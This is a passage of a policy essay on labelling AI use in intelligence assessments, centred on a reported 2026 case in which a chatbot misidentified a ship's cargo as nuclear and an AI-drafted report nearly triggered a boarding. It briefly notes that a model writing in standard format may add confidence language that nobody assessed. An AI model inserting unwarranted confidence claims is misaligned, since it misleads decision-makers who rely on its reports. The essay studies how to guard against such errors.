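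An agency could test this by giving officials assessments with both correct and incorrect AI findings, with and without labels, and recording what they decide. Finding enough officials would be difficult. To detect an effect as small as the one in the British survey, a simple comparison would need about 600 officials per group if ratings typically varied by about a point. Asking each official to judge many assessments would reduce the number needed.

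### How much to tell readers

The usual argument for using labels sparingly is that readers learn to ignore labels they see too often. If AI translates or ranks something for nearly every assessment, nearly every assessment will have a label. Some participants in the news study compared long disclosures to the cookie notices that people accept without reading. A minister who has seen "AI was used" on 200 papers may overlook the label on the next one, even if a model's finding is its main evidence.

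Labels can also make readers trust a judgment too much or too little. Hughes and colleagues warn that detailed information about a tool may lead decision-makers to give it more weight and discard other sources. A reader who distrusts the tool may instead discount the judgment too much. Suppose an analyst has already lowered a judgment from "very likely" to "likely" because the model sometimes mistakes cranes for launchers. A minister who sees the label and lowers the judgment again counts the same weakness twice. The assessment can prevent this by stating that the judgment already allows for the model's errors.

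Those who favour full notice can reply that the agency has a conflict of interest. It wants readers to value its products, and labels may make those products seem less reliable, so an agency that decides for itself what counts as "substantial" has a reason to set the threshold high. Readers also know things that analysts don't. An analyst may mention a vehicle only in passing, unaware that the defence secretary is about to order a strike on it and would want to know that a model had identified it.

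Full notice also helps agencies correct mistakes. If an agency discovers in June that its translation model has been confusing two kinds of rocket fuel since January, it has to find every assessment that used the model and warn the readers. It can't do that if analysts recorded only the uses that seemed important at the time.

This last argument is a strong reason to keep complete records, but they need not appear on the page. An agency could log every use of AI where analysts and inspectors can find it, and tell the reader only about uses that could change a key judgment. The engine assessment would then have 30 entries in the log and perhaps no label, while the launcher assessment would have a sentence in the main text. This would avoid most of the overload, and the agency could still trace errors. The conflict of interest would remain, so someone outside the analytic office would need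 to compare the log with the published labels from time to time.

### The British layered approach

Hughes and colleagues propose giving readers different amounts of technical information depending on what they want and what they are deciding. The main text should always make sense to someone with no technical knowledge. One participant thought a report had failed if it required "any skill and interpretation" from the reader. Readers could request information on the AI system's performance and limitations, for example in a technical annex. Before a major decision that relies heavily on AI, officials could also attend a short expert briefing.

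In the launcher assessment, the main text would need only a sentence or two on what the model did and who checked it. The annex could give the model's monthly precision in field checks, the kinds of photographs it was tested on, where its training data came from and how it performed on decoys.

Much of this could come from a model card, a standard record of a model's training data, intended use and limitations. NGA already has criteria for such cards and had accredited two models by May 2025, according to *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* (Whitworth, 2025). But a card describes a model in general, so the analyst would still have to explain how well the model works on photographs like the one in the assessment.

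The news study gives some support for this arrangement. Of the 34 participants whose answers Prajod and colleagues analysed, 22 preferred the detailed disclosure, even though it had reduced trust and subscriptions. Eleven preferred a one-line disclosure, and eight of those suggested a short notice with more detail for anyone who wanted it.

The expert briefings would take place immediately before officials meet to make the decision. The Joint Intelligence Organisation and the National Security Secretariat, which supports the National Security Council, would organise them, drawing on the government's chief scientific advisers and scientific advisory councils. Experts would explain the main technical details and limitations, and officials could consider the confidence ratings. Participants in the British exercise thought it essential to have an expert in the room. Hughes and colleagues expect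 the briefings may become unnecessary as decision-makers grow used to AI.

The officials who most need the optional annex or briefing may be the least likely to ask for it, because they don't know what could be wrong. Any limitation that could reverse a judgment therefore belongs in the main text. For example, if the photograph shows a snowy base and the model has never been tested on snow, the minister should learn that from the main text.

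An expert who reveals a serious flaw ten minutes before a meeting also leaves officials no time to look for other evidence, so a briefing the day before would be better whenever the decision can wait. A briefing devoted to the model may give its finding more prominence than an agent's report that nobody presents in person, which is the undue weight the study warns about. The expert could reduce that risk by starting with what the assessment's conclusion would be if the model were wrong.

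## The false report of nuclear cargo on a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false, and an analyst had used AI to produce it, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). The CNN story, published on 18 September, relies on anonymous sources.

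### How the analyst produced the report

The analyst worked for Special Operations Command Pacific, which runs American special operations in the Pacific. Schuler (2026) recounts in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the analyst queried a chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. The chatbot drew on public information and classified signals intelligence, and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then had AI write up the answer as a standard intelligence report, which went out to others in the military. The familiar format apparently made it look like conventional intelligence work.

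Accounts differ on what information the chatbot received. Brittiney V (2026) writes in *“Entirely False” Cargo Identification*, a post on a partisan blog, that the analyst gave it the manifest itself. Schuler and Feng (2026) say in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* that it received intelligence about the manifest, which could be as little as an intercepted call that mentioned a few crates.

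It is also unclear whether the chatbot invented a fact, which is often called hallucination, or drew a bad conclusion from a real one. Food packaging companies and uranium enrichment plants both use vacuum pumps, so the chatbot could have read an accurate report of pumps on board and wrongly concluded that the cargo was nuclear. An analyst could fairly easily catch an invented pump by checking the original intelligence, but catching a bad conclusion about a real pump takes someone who knows which kinds enrichment plants need.

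CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. According to Feng, it also could not determine whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. A former senior official told CNN, as quoted by Brittiney V, that the internal tools "are mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". If so, which kind of chatbot it was matters more for secrecy than for accuracy.

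### How close the military came to boarding

Four people familiar with the episode told CNN that the military made plans to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and another source said military planes were in the air, according to the CNN passages reproduced in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Just before the planned operation, officials examined the report more closely and discovered that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The military then called off the boarding.

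It is unclear why the officials looked again. They may always examine the underlying intelligence before a boarding, which would be a safeguard that works, though very late. Or one of them may have happened to have doubts, and the military avoided the mistake by luck.

One source called the report "entirely false", which the decision to call off the boarding supports. The source also said that it "almost started a war", but that is a guess about how China would have reacted. Brittiney V summarises Wall Street Journal reporting that American special forces boarded a ship in the Indian Ocean in late 2025, removed Chinese-made components that officials believed were going to Iran's missile programme, and let the ship continue. That boarding did not start a war, but it took place before the fighting with Iran, and the summary does not describe the ship as Chinese. Boarding a Chinese ship by mistake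 during a war would have been considerably riskier.

### Official reactions

CNN asked the Pentagon and the analyst's command for comment and got no reply, according to Schuler. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, also had no immediate comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

Within days, three Democratic senators wrote to Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, and Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to ask for an investigation, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons are the senior Democrats on the Senate's intelligence committee, armed services committee and defence spending subcommittee. They wanted inspectors general to have unrestricted access to examine the ship case and a strike on Minab in Iran,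 in which an AI targeting platform had reportedly relied on outdated geographical data. They also asked whether AI-enabled targeting had led to other significant failures that the public did not know about.

The letter does not independently confirm CNN's story. The senators cited "public reports" and referred only to a "potential AI-hallucination", although Warner and Reed sit on committees that receive classified information. A newsletter reposted by Sommer (2026) adds that one of CNN's sources said such errors were not isolated across the intelligence community. That account is third-hand, and an inspector general with access to the records could establish the facts much more reliably.

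The senators also criticised the 5 June withdrawal of the 2024 memorandum, but that can't explain the ship case, which almost certainly happened earlier. CNN places it in the spring, during the war. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which the senators also criticised, fits the dates better. When Hegseth announced it, he promised to "unleash experimentation" and "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". The timing alone does not show that the strategy led the analyst or the command to skip a check.

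The senators say strong tradecraft standards should ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No standard could achieve this, just as none has kept human errors out of intelligence. A more realistic aim would be to have a second person check any AI-derived finding before anyone sends up aircraft because of it.

Brest (2026) reported in *Pentagon inspector general leading oversight of Iran war* that in June, three months before CNN's story, the inspectors general of the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Agency for International Development were starting a comprehensive review of the war. It is unclear whether the review covers the ship.

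CNN also reported that American military and intelligence organisations used different AI systems and safety procedures, and had no single standard for verifying AI-generated information. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the Pentagon office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026, the month the war began. A full staff could have helped to write a common standard, though ten people could not have checked every report from every command.

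Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, had urged troops to be "very careful" about using AI in lethal operations, according to the Washington Examiner's *Head of US Special Operations Command wary of AI use in military* (1 June 2026). Nothing in his remarks connects them to the ship.

Analysts in China told the state-run Global Times that the case showed China and the United States urgently need to cooperate on AI safety. Feng quotes Shen Yi of Fudan University, who warned of the risks of putting speed ahead of verification. A state newspaper has an interest in publicising an American blunder, but the warning fits what CNN's sources described.

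### Finished intelligence or operational reporting

The report was probably closer to operational reporting than to finished intelligence. An analyst at a military command wrote it about a single ship, and forces began to act on it. Brittiney V calls it a finished intelligence report, but Schuler, also drawing on CNN, describes it only as a standard intelligence report.

The report contained an analytic judgment, because its claim about nuclear weapons was a conclusion about the cargo's purpose. Directive 203 covers quickly written analytic products as well as long assessments, so urgency alone would not have exempted the report.

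The directive may not have covered the analyst's command. ODNI's directives bind the 18 intelligence agencies, which do not include Special Operations Command but do include the Defense Intelligence Agency, which posts staff to military commands. Directives 203 and 505 may therefore have applied only if one of the 18 agencies employed the analyst, or if the Pentagon had adopted the same standards for its commands.

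The 2024 governance framework applies more clearly. It covered the Pentagon's national security systems, and using a chatbot's answer as a principal basis for boarding a foreign ship would have counted as high-impact. But someone had to recognise this in advance, and a command that approved a chatbot for summarising and drafting might never have assessed how well it identifies nuclear equipment.

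### Whether review or corroboration would have stopped it

Neither the framework nor Directive 505, if it applied, required anyone to compare the chatbot's answer with the original intelligence. The analyst and the command could therefore have followed both and still issued the false report. It is unclear whether the analyst made that comparison or whether a supervisor approved the report.

Officials went back to the underlying intelligence after the report went out and found the mistake in time to stop the boarding. If the analyst or a supervisor had done the same before releasing the report, it would probably not have gone out. The officials may have had advantages, however, such as access to an expert on nuclear equipment or a specific reason for suspicion.

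No published American AI rule required corroboration. The report might have seemed to meet Directive 203's general standard on using all relevant information, because the chatbot used both public information and intercepts. But neither source necessarily supported the conclusion. Suppose an intercept mentioned "pumps for the northern site" and a public shipping record named the company that sent them, but neither mentioned nuclear weapons. If the nuclear claim appeared only when the chatbot combined them, a report could cite both sources and still have no corroboration for its main point.

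A rule requiring analysts to name an independent source for the nuclear claim, or admit that they had none, would probably have exposed this weakness. It might not have prevented the boarding, because officials who fear that nuclear components are about to reach a port may not want to wait, and searching the ship is one way to check the claim. According to The Straits Times, CNN did not specify where the ship was heading, so it is hard to judge how long officials could have waited. If there was time, the military could have followed the ship while collectors looked for other evidence.

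### Whether stated uncertainty or disclosure would have stopped it

If Directive 203 applied, the report had to explain how likely it was that the cargo was nuclear-related and how well founded that judgment was. It is unclear whether the report did so. The analyst's second use of AI is a concern because a model asked to write in a standard format can easily add "we assess with high confidence" when nobody has made that assessment.

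A candid confidence statement would have explained that the identification came from a chatbot with no known track record of identifying nuclear cargo. That would have given an officer a reason to consult a nuclear expert before planning a boarding. But an analyst who believed the chatbot might sincerely have expressed high confidence. Even a low-confidence report might not have stopped the operation, because a commander could decide that a one-in-five chance of nuclear components justified a search.

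If Directive 505 applied, the report clearly met its threshold for notifying recipients, because AI identified the cargo and helped write the report. The 2024 framework's ban on unlabelled products based solely on AI is harder to apply. The crucial conclusion came from the chatbot, but the command could have argued that the report was also based on intercepts.

Readers apparently did not receive a clear notice of the AI use, since officials discovered it only when they investigated the report. The original may have had a notice that somebody left out when forwarding the report, or the command may have withheld the notice for security reasons. The directive's exemption for free public chatbots probably does not help explain the missing notice, because the analyst could not lawfully have entered secret intercepts into one.

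A label would not have corrected the cargo identification, but it might have led officials to check the identification before the aircraft took off. American officers in the middle of a war might have been less cautious than the senior officials in the British exercise. Even so, a label such as "A chatbot identified the cargo, and no analyst has checked its answer against the intercepts" would have made clear what they still needed to do.
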